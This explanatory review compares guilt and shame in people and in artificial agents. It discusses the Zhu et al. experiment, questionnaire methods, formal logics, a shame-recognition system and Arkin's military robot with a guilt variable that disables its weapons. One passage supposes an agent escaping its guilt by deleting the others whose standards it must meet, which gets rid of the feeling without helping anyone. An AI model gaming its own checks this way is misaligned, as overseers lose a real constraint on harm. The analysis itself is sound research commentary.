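Harm had a larger effect on guilt than on shame, and responsibility had a larger effect on shame than on guilt, as the theory predicts. The second result is surprising under Miceli and Castelfranchi's account, which makes responsibility a condition for guilt but not for shame.

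The study's design may explain that conflict. A student who was the only one to make a mistake was more responsible for the shock but also looked worse at the task than everyone else, so the extra shame may have come from looking incompetent. Researchers could separate the two by making one player's answer count for more than the others', which would change responsibility while keeping the number of mistakes the same.

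#### How guilt and shame became compensation

Students gave more tokens after outcomes that made them feel guiltier or more ashamed. Each extra point of guilt went with 0.22 more tokens, about twice the 0.10 for each extra point of shame. The average ratings of the two emotions were similar, so the difference wasn't because the students felt more guilt than shame.

Multiplying these figures by those in the table gives a rough idea of how much each emotion contributed. Going from the weakest shock to the strongest raises guilt by about 2.2 points, which corresponds to 0.49 tokens of compensation, and shame by about 0.7 points, or 0.07 tokens. Going from a mistake that all four players made to one that only the student made raises guilt by 1.7 points (0.38 tokens) and shame by 2.8 points (0.28 tokens). So even where shame rose more, guilt accounted for more of the extra compensation. These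 amounts are small, and the calculation treats a correlation between feelings and payments as if the feelings caused the payments.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a formula that would describe each student's payments directly. They compared eight, and the best was:

*U*(*D*) = −|*κ* × *H*/*W* + *η* − *D*|

*D* is the number of tokens the student gives, *H* is the level of harm from 1 to 4, and *W* is the number of players who made a mistake. The utility, *U*, is how much the student favours giving *D* tokens. It is highest when *D* equals *κ* × *H*/*W* + *η*, the amount the student thinks the receiver deserves, and it falls as *D* rises above or drops below that amount. The parameter *η* is what the student would give regardless of the harm, and *κ* is how strongly the student responds to their share of the harm.

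For example, a student might have a *κ* of 1.5 and an *η* of 1 (invented values). If this student alone causes the strongest shock, *H*/*W* is 4 and the ideal payment is 7 tokens. If one other player also made a mistake, *H*/*W* is 2 and the payment falls to 4. If all four players made mistakes, *H*/*W* is 1 and the payment falls to 2.5, the same as if the student alone had caused the weakest shock.

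The main rival formulas multiplied harm by responsibility instead of dividing harm among the wrongdoers. The difference shows in how quickly compensation falls as more people share the blame:

| Players who made a mistake | Strongest shock, divided among them | Strongest shock, multiplied by responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The first accomplice makes by far the biggest difference if people divide the harm, while each accomplice makes the same difference if they multiply. The students' payments fitted division better, which matches the well-known finding that people feel less responsible when others are involved.

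The best-performing formula matched 31% of the payments exactly, compared with 9% for guessing among the 11 possible amounts. It has no term for keeping tokens for oneself, probably because only 5 yuan was at stake in a round while someone else was apparently getting an electric shock. Self-interest might well affect payments if compensation cost people a month's wages.

The formula also has no term for guilt or shame, so a designer could program this pattern of compensation without an emotion variable. Students whose payments closely followed either emotion had a higher *κ*, but *κ* could also reflect other motives, such as feeling indebted to the receiver.

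#### What the brain scans add

The scans partly supported the idea that people divide harm among wrongdoers. As the student's share of the harm rose, activity fell in the posterior insula, which other studies have linked to unfairness, and in the striatum, which helps to calculate value. No region responded significantly to harm alone or to harm multiplied by responsibility. The researchers caution that the brain may still process harm separately in a way their scanner could not detect.

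The brain scans are weaker evidence that guilt and shame lead to compensation through different brain regions. Activity in one region in the middle of the frontal lobe was associated with compensation driven by either emotion. The lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their impulses, seemed to matter more for shame, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because ashamed people have to choose between several strategies. But the difference between the two emotions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Another region seemed specific to guilt, but the researchers dropped a follow-up check because it produced usable data from only 15 students.

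Students who responded to responsibility with more shame also showed weaker responses in brain areas used to work out what others are thinking. This fits the claim that ashamed people attend less to the victim. However, the finding is a correlation between people, and brain scans cannot show whether the shame or the weaker response came first.

The editors of the journal *eLife* called the study's evidence "compelling". The study compares guilt and shame as motives for compensation better than older experiments did, since those often used different events to produce each emotion. But it cannot show that shame leads to withdrawal, because the students could not hide a mistake, leave the game or blame another player. They could always repair the harm, and shame went with compensation. This fits Leach and Cidam's finding that shame goes with constructive behaviour when repair is possible.

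### What questionnaires, memories and games can show

Questionnaires measure how people usually react, and researchers can compare the answers with what those people do years later. The item about the blamed coworker comes from the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, or TOSCA, which Tangney's group used in much of its research. The guilt answer includes wanting to put things right, so someone who feels terrible but does nothing about it will get a low guilt score. If a study finds that people with high guilt scores make amends, it has partly found that people who say they make amends do so.

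The same problem affects shame, because the answers scored as shame often include avoiding people. *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness* defines a typical guilt-prone response as judging one's behaviour badly and approaching others, and a typical shame-prone response as judging oneself badly and avoiding them. It also reports that five questionnaires based on different theories gave consistent results: the guilt scales largely measured one thing and the shame scales another. This agreement doesn't show that guilt leads to repair, because scales can agree when they all count repair as part of guilt.

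The objection cannot explain the link between guilt-proneness and arrest records in the inmate study, because the wording of a questionnaire cannot make that link true by definition. But a habit of putting things right, rather than the feeling of guilt, may have kept the guilt-prone inmates out of jail. This matters for machines because a programmer can build the habit without the feeling.

The GASP questionnaire scores feeling bad about one's behaviour separately from wanting to repair it. Zhu and colleagues gave it to their students before the game. Feeling bad about one's behaviour had a correlation of 0.39 with compensation, and wanting to repair had one of 0.33. The feeling therefore predicted compensation at least as well as the stated wish to repair, as defenders of guilt would hope. The correlations for the two shame scales were 0.20 and 0.16, and neither was statistically significant.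 With only 42 students, though, the gap between 0.33 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

Montes Sánchez (2014), in *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, makes the more basic objection that research using the TOSCA distinguishes too simply between guilt and shame and treats "moral" as if it meant "helpful to others". By that standard, the guilty person who compensates a victim with a bystander's money might look moral to a researcher who measured only what the victim received.

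Researchers ask people to describe a time when they felt guilty or ashamed and then see what they do. The emotions in these recalled episodes were real, but the events differ in more than the emotion. If people's guilty memories are mostly about hurting friends and their shameful ones about failing exams, guilt will seem to cause more repair because an exam has no victim to compensate. Imagined scenarios solve this by keeping the event the same, but they require people to predict their own feelings.

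All of these methods depend on people using the words "guilt" and "shame" as psychologists do. *The Moralizing Effect* notes that people often feel both and do not consistently distinguish the two terms. Some researchers ask about actions instead. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Landers and colleagues that measured guilt by whether people would apologise, and shame by whether they would avoid the victim for a while. In that study, liking the victim predicted guilt and fearing the victim predicted shame. Asking about actions avoids the vocabulary problem, but it again makes repair part of the definition of guilt.

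Better measures may show smaller differences between guilt and shame. Dempsey (2017), in *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, quotes the view that the two are "more alike than different" and that research finds small differences of degree. The results from Beijing seem to fit this view, since both emotions rose with harm and responsibility, and both were associated with more compensation.

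In laboratory games, researchers can present everyone with the same event and record what people actually give up. However, the stakes are usually low, and the rules limit what people can do about their feelings. A fairer test of the claim about withdrawal would let players compensate the victim, pay to keep their mistake secret, blame someone else or leave. It would also need a third person whose money they could take.

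## Formal models that represent both emotions

Researchers who write shame as a formula have to decide whether an ashamed agent believes it could have acted otherwise, a question psychologists can leave open. They have decided differently, so their models differ on whether an agent can feel both guilt and shame about the same act.

### The OCC model has shame but no guilt

Many emotional agents are based on *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, a book by Ortony, Clore and Collins first published in 1988. Computer scientists call its theory the OCC model, after their initials. The theory groups emotions by what people react to. People judge events by their goals, actions by their standards and objects by their tastes. In *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009) attribute the theory's popularity with programmers to its simplicity, since a small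 set of judgements produces all 22 types of emotion.

Shame is classed as a reaction to actions. An agent is ashamed when it disapproves of its own blameworthy action, and proud when it approves of its own praiseworthy one. Guilt is not among the 22 types. Ortony and colleagues wrote that they "do not think that there is a distinct emotion of feeling guilty". They saw guilt as a mixture of emotions such as shame and regret, perhaps with a belief that one was technically responsible. The second edition (2022) has 24 types, but its index still lists only "guilt, feelings of" and no guilt type.

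The OCC model treats guilt and shame as distinct, but what it calls shame has the trigger that the act-self criterion gives to guilt, a particular act that broke a standard. Ortony, Clore and Collins also held that shame requires an inexcusable violation and guilt does not. If that is right, people can feel guilty about an excusable lapse without feeling shame, so shame can't be part of every case of guilt.

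Programs built on the model use its emotion terms. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, publishes a table of appraisals for ALMA, a toolkit for emotional characters. The table lists shame as the result of an agent's own bad act and remorse as the result of such an act together with a bad event, but it has no entry for guilt.

Adam and colleagues wrote 20 of the 22 types as logical formulas. In their version, an agent is ashamed of an action and its result when three conditions hold:

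- The agent believes that it did the action and that the result came about.
- The result went against one of the agent's own ideals.
- Before acting, the agent thought it unlikely that it would do such a thing or that the action would turn out this way.

Adam and colleagues give the example of a rich, elegant woman caught stealing clothes from an exclusive boutique. She is ashamed because stealing is against her ideals and she would never have expected it of herself. They added the third condition, that the act be unexpected, because people often break standards without being ashamed. But under this condition, a practised shoplifter who fully expects to steal is never ashamed, whatever their ideals. Nor can they feel remorse, which Adam and colleagues define as shame plus distress about the result. A designer who wanted an agent to correct its habits would need it to feel shame or remorse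 even about acts it expected of itself.

An agent built this way also cannot represent guilt without shame, because its nearest equivalent to guilt contains shame. It cannot be ashamed of a disability or an ugly nose unless the developer treats the trait as an action. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express the thought "if I had not done it, this would not have happened", and they instead assume that the agent believes it.

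### Guilt as a wrong the agent could have avoided

In *Coping with shame and sense of guilt*, Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi (2009) distinguish the two emotions starting from Miceli and Castelfranchi's contrast between harmfulness and inadequacy. Guilty people see themselves as harmful, like a sharp knife, and ashamed people see themselves as inadequate, like a dull one. The paper credits this image to Miceli.

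Their logic describes the world as a series of states linked by actions. The past is a single line, but the future branches, so one can go back to the moment before an act and ask where a different choice could have led. Some states are violations, meaning that they are bad by a particular agent's standards. Each agent also has significant others, the agents whose standards it has the goal of meeting. The two conditions are:

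```
guilt:  B_i( Sig(i,j) ∧ V_j ∧ DONE_i(a) ∧ P⟨i:ā⟩¬V_j )  →  guilty(i,a,j)
shame:  B_i( Sig(i,j) ∧ V_j ∧ DONE_i(a) ∧ P[i:ā]V_j )   →  ashamed(i,a,j)
```

`B_i` means that agent *i* believes everything in the brackets. The first three beliefs are the same for both emotions: *j* is one of *i*'s significant others, the present state is a violation for *j*, and *i* has just done *a*. The last belief is about what could have followed from not doing *a* (written `ā`) at the moment before the act (`P`). For guilt, *i* believes that not doing *a* could have avoided the violation, while for shame, *i* believes that it would have led to a violation anyway.

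Suppose Omar stays in a meeting and leaves his daughter Lena waiting outside her school. He cares about her standards, and he knows that he stayed and that he has let her down. He feels guilty if he believes he could have reached the school in time by leaving the meeting. He feels ashamed if he believes she would have had to wait anyway, because he never learned to drive and the bus is slow.

Turrini and colleagues' logic does not use the public-private criterion, because other people's standards matter equally to guilt and shame. If an agent holds a value that the others don't share, the researchers speak of guilt or shame "towards the self". If the others hold a value that the agent rejects, the researchers expect pride or loneliness instead.

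#### Why the two emotions exclude each other

An outcome cannot be both avoidable and unavoidable. Turrini and colleagues therefore conclude that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot be guilty and ashamed of the same act towards the same person. Omar could still be guilty towards Lena and ashamed towards his mother, or guilty of one act and ashamed of another.

The two formulas are not quite enough to prove that guilt and shame exclude each other. They are one-way implications, so they give conditions under which each emotion arises but do not rule out its arising in other ways. The proof works only if the converse implications also hold, so that each emotion arises only under its stated conditions. Turrini and colleagues probably intend this, since they say that "guilty" and "ashamed" will be abbreviations for the conditions.

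Turrini and colleagues apply their logic to Bill Clinton, who in 1998 first denied an affair with Monica Lewinsky and later accepted full responsibility for it, in what the press called his days of shame. In the logic, he is guilty towards his wife because he could have refrained from the affair. They model his shame through his lie to the public, assuming that a president who lies once lacks moral integrity from then on, whatever he does next. He is therefore guilty of the lie and afterwards ashamed of his lack of integrity, which he can no longer change.

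The shame formula does not fully capture the psychological idea behind it. If a landslide had closed the only road to the school, Omar would also believe that Lena would have had to wait anyway. The formula would count him as ashamed, although the landslide has nothing to do with any inadequacy of his. The formula also requires an action even when the shame is about a trait. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and believes that their nose falls short of a friend's standards counts as ashamed of eating breakfast, because their nose would have fallen short even if they had not eaten.

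The formula is also stricter than Miceli and Castelfranchi's later account, in which ashamed people may not think about responsibility at all. The formula requires an ashamed agent to believe that it could not have avoided the violation.

#### How an agent silences the feeling

Turrini and colleagues also describe how agents defend themselves against both emotions, depending on their self-esteem:

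| | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty agent** | Decides that it was not so bad, or drops the significant other | Decides that the outcome was unavoidable |
| **Ashamed agent** | Drops the significant other | Stops believing that the outcome was unavoidable |

An agent that follows both rules in the right-hand column could alternate between guilt and shame forever. If Omar has low self-esteem, he escapes his guilt by telling himself that he would have been late anyway. But that belief makes him ashamed. To escape the shame, he decides that he could have been on time after all, which makes him feel guilty again. Turrini and colleagues note that a change of belief about responsibility can turn one feeling into the other, but they do not mention that this could repeat endlessly.

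For each pair of agents, the model stores the states that one considers bad because of the other. If Omar drops Lena as a significant other, the model deletes the entries that came from her. If his mother also disapproves of leaving a child waiting, that state remains bad for him until he drops her too. He can also add a new significant other and adopt what that person counts as violations, or replace a strict friend with a lenient one. A designer who gave a machine this kind of guilt would have to stop it from editing its list of significant others, or it could get rid of its guilt without helping anyone.

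Turrini and colleagues say that guilty people want to make amends, but their formulas for reactions include only changes of belief and changes to the list of significant others. The formal agent makes excuses, but nothing in those formulas makes it apologise or compensate anyone. The model would need an extra rule to produce reparative action, which is the main reason designers give for preferring guilt.

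The logic also covers groups. Suppose two neighbours could have put out a fire only by working together. Turrini and colleagues allow the pair to be guilty even if neither neighbour is guilty alone. If a group is ashamed, however, each member is ashamed too. The logic treats guilt as either present or absent, so it cannot represent the finding of Zhu and colleagues that people compensate a victim less when more wrongdoers share the blame.

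### Two consistent theories that disagree

Adam and colleagues argue that OCC theory has no contradictions because their logic is consistent. But this shows only that their formulas are consistent, and the formulas omit two of the emotion types and ignore how strong an emotion is. The parts of the theory they did not formalise, including the passage about guilt as a mixture, could still contain a contradiction.

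Consistency also does not establish which theory is right. In Adam and colleagues' logic, anyone who feels remorse about an act is also ashamed of it, whereas in Turrini and colleagues' logic, nobody who is guilty of an act can be ashamed of it towards the same person. Both sets of definitions can be consistent, but if remorse is the OCC counterpart of guilt, they cannot both describe people correctly.

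The evidence from people counts against strict exclusion. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, students felt both emotions about the same electric shocks. Defenders of exclusion could reply that the students switched quickly between two beliefs, or that they felt guilty towards the receiver and ashamed in front of the other players. Ratings collected after the game can't rule out either explanation.

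Formalising the theories makes the disagreement precise enough to test. An experimenter could vary only whether participants believe they could have avoided a harm. On Turrini and colleagues' account, shame should replace guilt when people learn that the harm was unavoidable. If both emotions faded instead, the shame formula would be wrong about people, even if it were logically consistent.

A theory that is wrong about people might still be useful to a designer. An agent should record whether it could have avoided a harm, because this separates failures that call for a different choice next time from those that call for a new skill or better equipment. But researchers have to run the agent to find out whether the distinction improves its behaviour, since a proof can't establish that.

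### Guilt as a number in a simulated population

Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor (2013), in *Moral Guilt*, did run their agents. They too define guilt by comparing what happened with what could have happened, but their guilt has degrees:

*Guilt* = ideality of the actual outcome − ideality of the best outcome the agent could have brought about

Ideality measures how well an outcome fits the agent's moral values. The agent finds the best alternative by changing its own move and keeping everyone else's the same. Guilt is 0 if the agent could not have done better and negative otherwise. The agent chooses its moves to maximise its payoff plus *c* × *guilt*, where *c* is the weight it gives to guilt. The model contains no shame. If nothing the agent did could have helped, it would be ashamed in Turrini and colleagues' model, but in this one its guilt is 0.

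Gaudou and colleagues compared two moral ideals. The first, from the economist John Harsanyi, is the highest total payoff. The second, from the philosopher John Rawls, is the highest payoff for whoever is worst off. Their agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the table earlier, each increased by 1:

| Agent's move, partner's move | Agent's payoff, partner's payoff | Guilt under the total ideal | Guilt under the worst-off ideal |
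|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 |

For example, an agent that defects against a cooperator produces a total of 3 when it could have produced 4, so its guilt under the total ideal is −1. Its guilt under the worst-off ideal is −2, because it leaves its partner with 0 when both could have had 2.

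The simulation had one agent for each value of *c* from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. In each of 5,000 rounds, the program paired the agents at random. Each agent remembered how often each partner had cooperated with it and chose the move that would benefit it more if the partner kept cooperating at the same rate.

Under the total ideal, guilt works like the fixed penalty for defecting described earlier. Agents with *c* below 1 always defected and those with *c* above 1 always cooperated, so the agents that minded guilt more did worse on average.

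Under the worst-off ideal, agents that were more sensitive to guilt did better on average than those that were insensitive to it. An agent with *c* above 0.5 gains more by cooperating with a partner who always cooperates, because cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2*c*. It still defects against a partner who always defects, because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns −*c*. If *c* is 2, it cooperates with any partner who has cooperated more than half the time. These agents could cooperate with one another without letting defectors exploit them.

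This protection comes from an odd feature of how guilt is defined. An agent that cooperates with a defector incurs guilt because it is itself the worst-off player, with 0 points, and could have had 1 by defecting. Few people would call this guilt, since the agent is penalising itself for letting someone take advantage of it.

Gaudou and colleagues conclude that, "from an evolutionary point of view", values like Rawls's emerge. The simulation doesn't support this, because no agent reproduced or died and the values of *c* never changed. It shows which agents earned more in one fixed population, where agents with extreme guilt were as common as agents with none.

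Gaudou and colleagues also report no variation across 20 runs, which is hard to explain because the agents chose their first moves at random. Under the worst-off ideal, two agents that both defected at their first meeting should each expect the other to keep defecting, and so should never cooperate. Random first moves should therefore have left different pairs defecting in different runs.

### Shame in a model of the user

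An agent may need a model of shame to deal with people who feel it, even if its designer never wants the agent itself to be ashamed. Designers of a care robot, for instance, want it to estimate shame in patients. *MARSSI* (Gebhard, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that tries to recognise shame in people practising for job interviews.

Shame is difficult to recognise because people rarely show it openly. Gebhard and colleagues assume that people cover it with another emotion, and they take four ways of doing so from the work of Donald Nathanson:

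| Strategy | New view of the situation | Covering emotion | Typical signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The shameful thing did not happen | Joy | Smiling, leaning back, looking away |
| Withdrawal | The person takes control by shutting out the situation | Distress or fear | Few movements, lip biting, looking away |
| Attack self | The fault is an ugly trait that the person can change | Disgust | A disgusted expression, looking down |
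| Attack other | The other person is to blame | Reproach | Leaning forward, sweeping gestures, an angry expression |

MARSSI extends ALMA, so it also treats shame as disapproval of one's own bad act. When the interviewer asks an embarrassing question, the program runs seven simulations of the applicant in parallel. In the first, the applicant dislikes the situation, for example because it is noisy. In the second, the applicant disapproves of something the interviewer did. The other five simulate shame, once without a covering emotion and once with each of the four strategies. As the applicant reacts, software analyses their face, gaze, posture and voice and updates its estimate of how well each simulation fits.

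To train the system, an interviewer put 20 people through a role-play with five situations designed to shame them. For example, the interviewer asked where they had found their outfit and said it didn't suit them. Three students who did not know the purpose of the study independently labelled the strategy in each of the 100 recordings, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73). They chose "attack self" 105 times, "avoidance" 98 times, "withdrawal" 83 times and "attack other" 14 times.

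Gebhard and colleagues trained the program on half of the data and tested it on the other half. When it reported avoidance, it was right 82% of the time. The figures were 65% for attack self and 64% for withdrawal, and there were too few examples of attack other to train the program to recognise it. A program that always answered "attack self" would match about 35% of the students' labels. MARSSI therefore detected real patterns in how people behaved, though from a small sample.

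These figures measure agreement with observers' judgements of how an applicant was coping with shame. They do not show that the applicant was ashamed, because the labels were not based on the applicants' own accounts of their feelings. An applicant who smiled and looked away after the remark about the outfit might have been ashamed or found the interviewer absurd.

The program also does not simulate guilt. If a question reminded an applicant of a lie on their CV and they wanted to correct it, the nearest match would be shame. The remark about clothes has the opposite problem, since wearing an unflattering outfit is hardly blameworthy. Gebhard and colleagues fit the remark into the OCC scheme by assuming that it brings back a memory of something blameworthy.

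After the interview, a virtual coach called Tom talks to the applicant about what the system detected. Tom describes the signals and the emotion covering the shame, but only hints at the shame itself, because naming it outright could hurt the applicant.

Two 2021 papers by members of the same group continued this work. *Towards a deeper modeling of emotions* (Schneeberger, Hladky and colleagues, 2021) applies a new modelling method to shame. *Understanding Shame Signals* (Hladký, Schneeberger and Gebhard, 2021) presents a plan for a study of why people smile and laugh when they are ashamed, as participants in the group's earlier studies had done. Most recognition systems interpret both as enjoyment, so a coach that relied on one might mistake an applicant's shame at a humiliating question for enjoyment.

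## A robot prototype with a guilt variable and no shame variable

Arkin and Ulam, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a simulated military robot a variable for guilt and none for shame. *An ethical adaptor* (2009) introduces the component that contains this variable, and Arkin and colleagues described it more fully in 2012. The component, called the ethical adaptor, raises the robot's guilt when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

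*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the US Army Research Office, describes the whole system as an artificial conscience. Arkin hoped it would let robots act more humanely than people do under extreme stress.

### Checking an attack before it happens

Most of this conscience is a set of fixed rules. A component called the ethical governor sits between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. The ethical governor blocks any attack that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force.

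The robot may attack only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, the attack breaks none of the prohibitions, and at least one order requires it. The governor then searches the robot's weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot doesn't fire.

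In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack, and its control program orders it to fire. One rule prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan also require the governor to notify the robot's planning system, which can then look for another plan.

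The governor can only account for harm that the robot predicts. If a bomb kills people who were not in the robot's prediction, the attack has already passed every check, and without the adaptor the next attack would face the same checks. The adaptor compares the actual harm with the prediction and can restrict the robot for the rest of the mission.

### The reasons for choosing guilt

Arkin and colleagues justify their choice with the act-self criterion. They argue that a guilty agent condemns only its action, so it can reconsider what it did and do better in future. They cite the review by Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek for the claim that guilt leads to constructive change.

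That review is about people, but its point that a judgement of one act can show what to change also applies to a machine. Whether the adaptor benefits depends on how much it stores about each act.

Arkin and colleagues also wanted to give the robot compassion but found few models of it to work from. They argue that a robot that obeys the laws of war already shows compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. By that reasoning, the governor already provides compassion, and guilt matters only when the rules have failed to prevent harm.

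The laboratory had also run an online survey, which closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 49% thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be, and 75% opposed anger. Americans were less willing than others to give military robots emotions. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the figures may not reflect what soldiers or the public think.

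### A formula for guilt in people

To calculate the robot's guilt, Arkin and colleagues adapted a model of guilt in people. Smits (2003), in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*, developed it with Paul De Boeck from a kind of model common in educational testing. In those models, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, a person's chance of feeling guilty depends on the person and the situation:

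logit(*P*) = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

*P* is the probability that the person feels guilty. *β* is the guilt-inducing power of the situation, and *θ* is the person's threshold, which is higher for people who seldom feel guilty. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). When *β* equals *θ*, the logit is 0 and *P* is 50%. The weight *a* sets how sharply *P* changes as *β* moves away from *θ*.

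Smits and De Boeck then broke *β* down into components. They took ten situations from students' accounts of feeling guilty and collected questionnaires from 268 students aged 17 to 19. For each situation, the students said whether they would feel they had violated a norm, worry about what they had done, want to make up for it, and feel guilty.

Smits and De Boeck left two other components suggested by the literature out of the main study. They treated responsibility as a fact about the situation rather than part of people's reactions, because twelve judges largely agreed on whether each situation involved it. The judges' ratings of negative self-judgment and norm violation had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten situations, so the two were almost impossible to tell apart.

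The power of a situation is a weighted sum of the three remaining components, plus a small constant, *τ*:

*β* = 0.245 × norm violation + 0.591 × worrying + 0.300 × wanting to make amends − 0.082

One situation is breaking up with someone who turns out to have been in love with you. Its component values are −0.245, 0.507 and 0.089, which give a *β* of 0.184. The table shows what the model predicts for someone with a threshold of 0:

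| Situation | *β* | *a* | Chance of feeling guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a friend's secret | 1.07 | 2 | 90% |
| The break-up | 0.18 | 2 | 59% |
| Leaving a brass band after learning the trumpet there for free | −2.24 | 1 | 10% |

Someone less prone to guilt, with a threshold of 1, has only a 54% chance of feeling guilty about the secret.

The formula described these answers well. Its values of *β* correlated at 0.99 with values estimated directly from the question about guilt. But Smits and De Boeck warn against generalising from ten situations and one age group. The students also only imagined the situations, and the questionnaire did not ask about shame. A designer can therefore use the model to calculate guilt, but it gives no reason to prefer guilt to shame.

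### From a probability to an amount

A robot that accumulates guilt needs an amount to add after each attack, not a probability. Arkin and colleagues get one by dropping the logit:

*Guilt* = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

The right-hand side looks the same as before, but almost every symbol in it has changed its meaning:

| Symbol | In people | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | Power of a situation, from norm violation, worrying and wanting to make amends | Power of an attack, from casualties and damage |
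| Component weights | Estimated from students' answers | Chosen by the designer |
| *τ* | A constant estimated from the answers | A number derived from operator input |
| *θ* | How hard it is to make this person feel guilty | A value set for each robot before the mission |
| *a* | How sharply the chance of guilt depends on *β* − *θ* | A discount for important missions, from 0 to 1 |

The change to *a* matters most. In Smits and De Boeck's model, lowering *a* makes people's reactions less predictable by moving the chance of guilt towards 50%, so someone facing a situation below their threshold becomes more likely to feel guilty. In the robot, halving *a* halves the guilt. The psychological model therefore does not support the discount.

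Arkin and colleagues say they chose this model partly because its threshold resembles the level of guilt at which the robot must stop attacking. But *θ* concerns a person's reaction to a single situation, and Smits and De Boeck's model has no running total, whereas the robot's limit applies to everything it has done during the mission.

The robot also lacks all three components of human guilt. Nothing in the adaptor corresponds to worrying, which had the largest weight in people. Nothing corresponds to wanting to make amends either, although the designers chose guilt for its potential to bring about constructive change.

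### What raises the robot's guilt and what the guilt does

After every attack, the robot uses its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence to estimate civilian casualties, casualties on its own side and damage to civilian buildings. It compares each figure with the estimate the governor made before the attack. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, the adaptor increases the guilt variable. Criticism from an operator or other friendly personnel can also raise it.

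The procedure for attacks comes to a few lines:

```
after each attack:
    compare the actual harm with the estimate
    if it exceeds the estimate by more than the tolerance:
        guilt = guilt + a × (weighted harm + τ − θ)
    for each class of weapon:
        if guilt > threshold for that class: disable it
```

The weighted harm has four components, with these weights in the demonstration:

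| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military importance allows | 25 |

Because the first weight is infinite, one unexpected casualty on the robot's own side is enough to disable every weapon.

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive classes have the lowest. As guilt accumulates, the robot loses those classes first and has to attack with less destructive weapons. At maximum guilt it can't attack at all, though it can stay in the field and carry out reconnaissance. Guilt never fades during a mission, so the robot can't regain weapons by making harmless attacks.

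Operators can override the restriction if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review afterwards. This lets commanders rearm a robot they urgently need if the adaptor has disarmed it. But it also returns the decision to people under the stress of battle, whose judgement the project hoped to improve on.

Harm that the robot predicted adds no guilt. If the governor approves an attack that it expects to kill three civilians, and the attack kills three, the robot's guilt does not increase. Arkin and colleagues designed it this way because they want guilt to result only from unintended effects. A person in the same position might well feel guilty about all three deaths. Under this rule, a robot that always overestimated harm would never incur guilt from an attack, although the governor would block more of its attacks.

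### The published example

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy soldiers. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Its maximum guilt is 100, and *a* is 0.75 because the mission has medium military necessity.

The helicopter finds an enemy unit in the first zone and drops a bomb, having estimated that no civilians will die and that buildings will not suffer excessive damage. Ground forces then discover that the bomb has killed two civilians, and the robot detects that it has badly damaged a nearby building. Arkin and colleagues count each underestimate as one step, and calculate:

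0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This exceeds the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the second zone, the helicopter has to use its missiles. These also kill more civilians than it estimated, so guilt reaches the maximum and the helicopter loses all its remaining weapons.

The two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The underestimate of civilian casualties contributes 37.5, and the underestimate of building damage contributes 18.75. With these weights, guilt mostly measures how wrong the robot's predictions were.

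The importance of the mission also changes the result. Arkin and colleagues give values of *a* for low and high military necessity, so one can repeat the calculation for the same attack:

| Military necessity | *a* | Guilt from one attack | Attacks needed to exceed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

If every attack did the same harm, a robot on a mission of high necessity would have killed six civilians by the time it lost all its weapons, compared with four on the other missions. The laws of war permit more unintended harm when the military advantage is greater, but the two most heavily weighted civilian components already reflect this, because they count only the harm beyond what the target's importance allows. Multiplying the result by *a* gives important missions a second allowance, for harm already classed as excessive.

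#### Two problems with the arithmetic

The term 0 × ∞ has no defined value. Arkin and colleagues evidently treat it as 0, because nobody on the robot's side was hurt. A program that followed the formula literally could instead produce "not a number", a special value that computers' standard arithmetic for decimal numbers gives for 0 × ∞ and for any sum that includes it. Checking whether that value is greater than a threshold always returns "false", so the robot would keep its weapons whatever it did. A separate rule that disables all weapons after any casualty on the robot's own side would avoid the problem.

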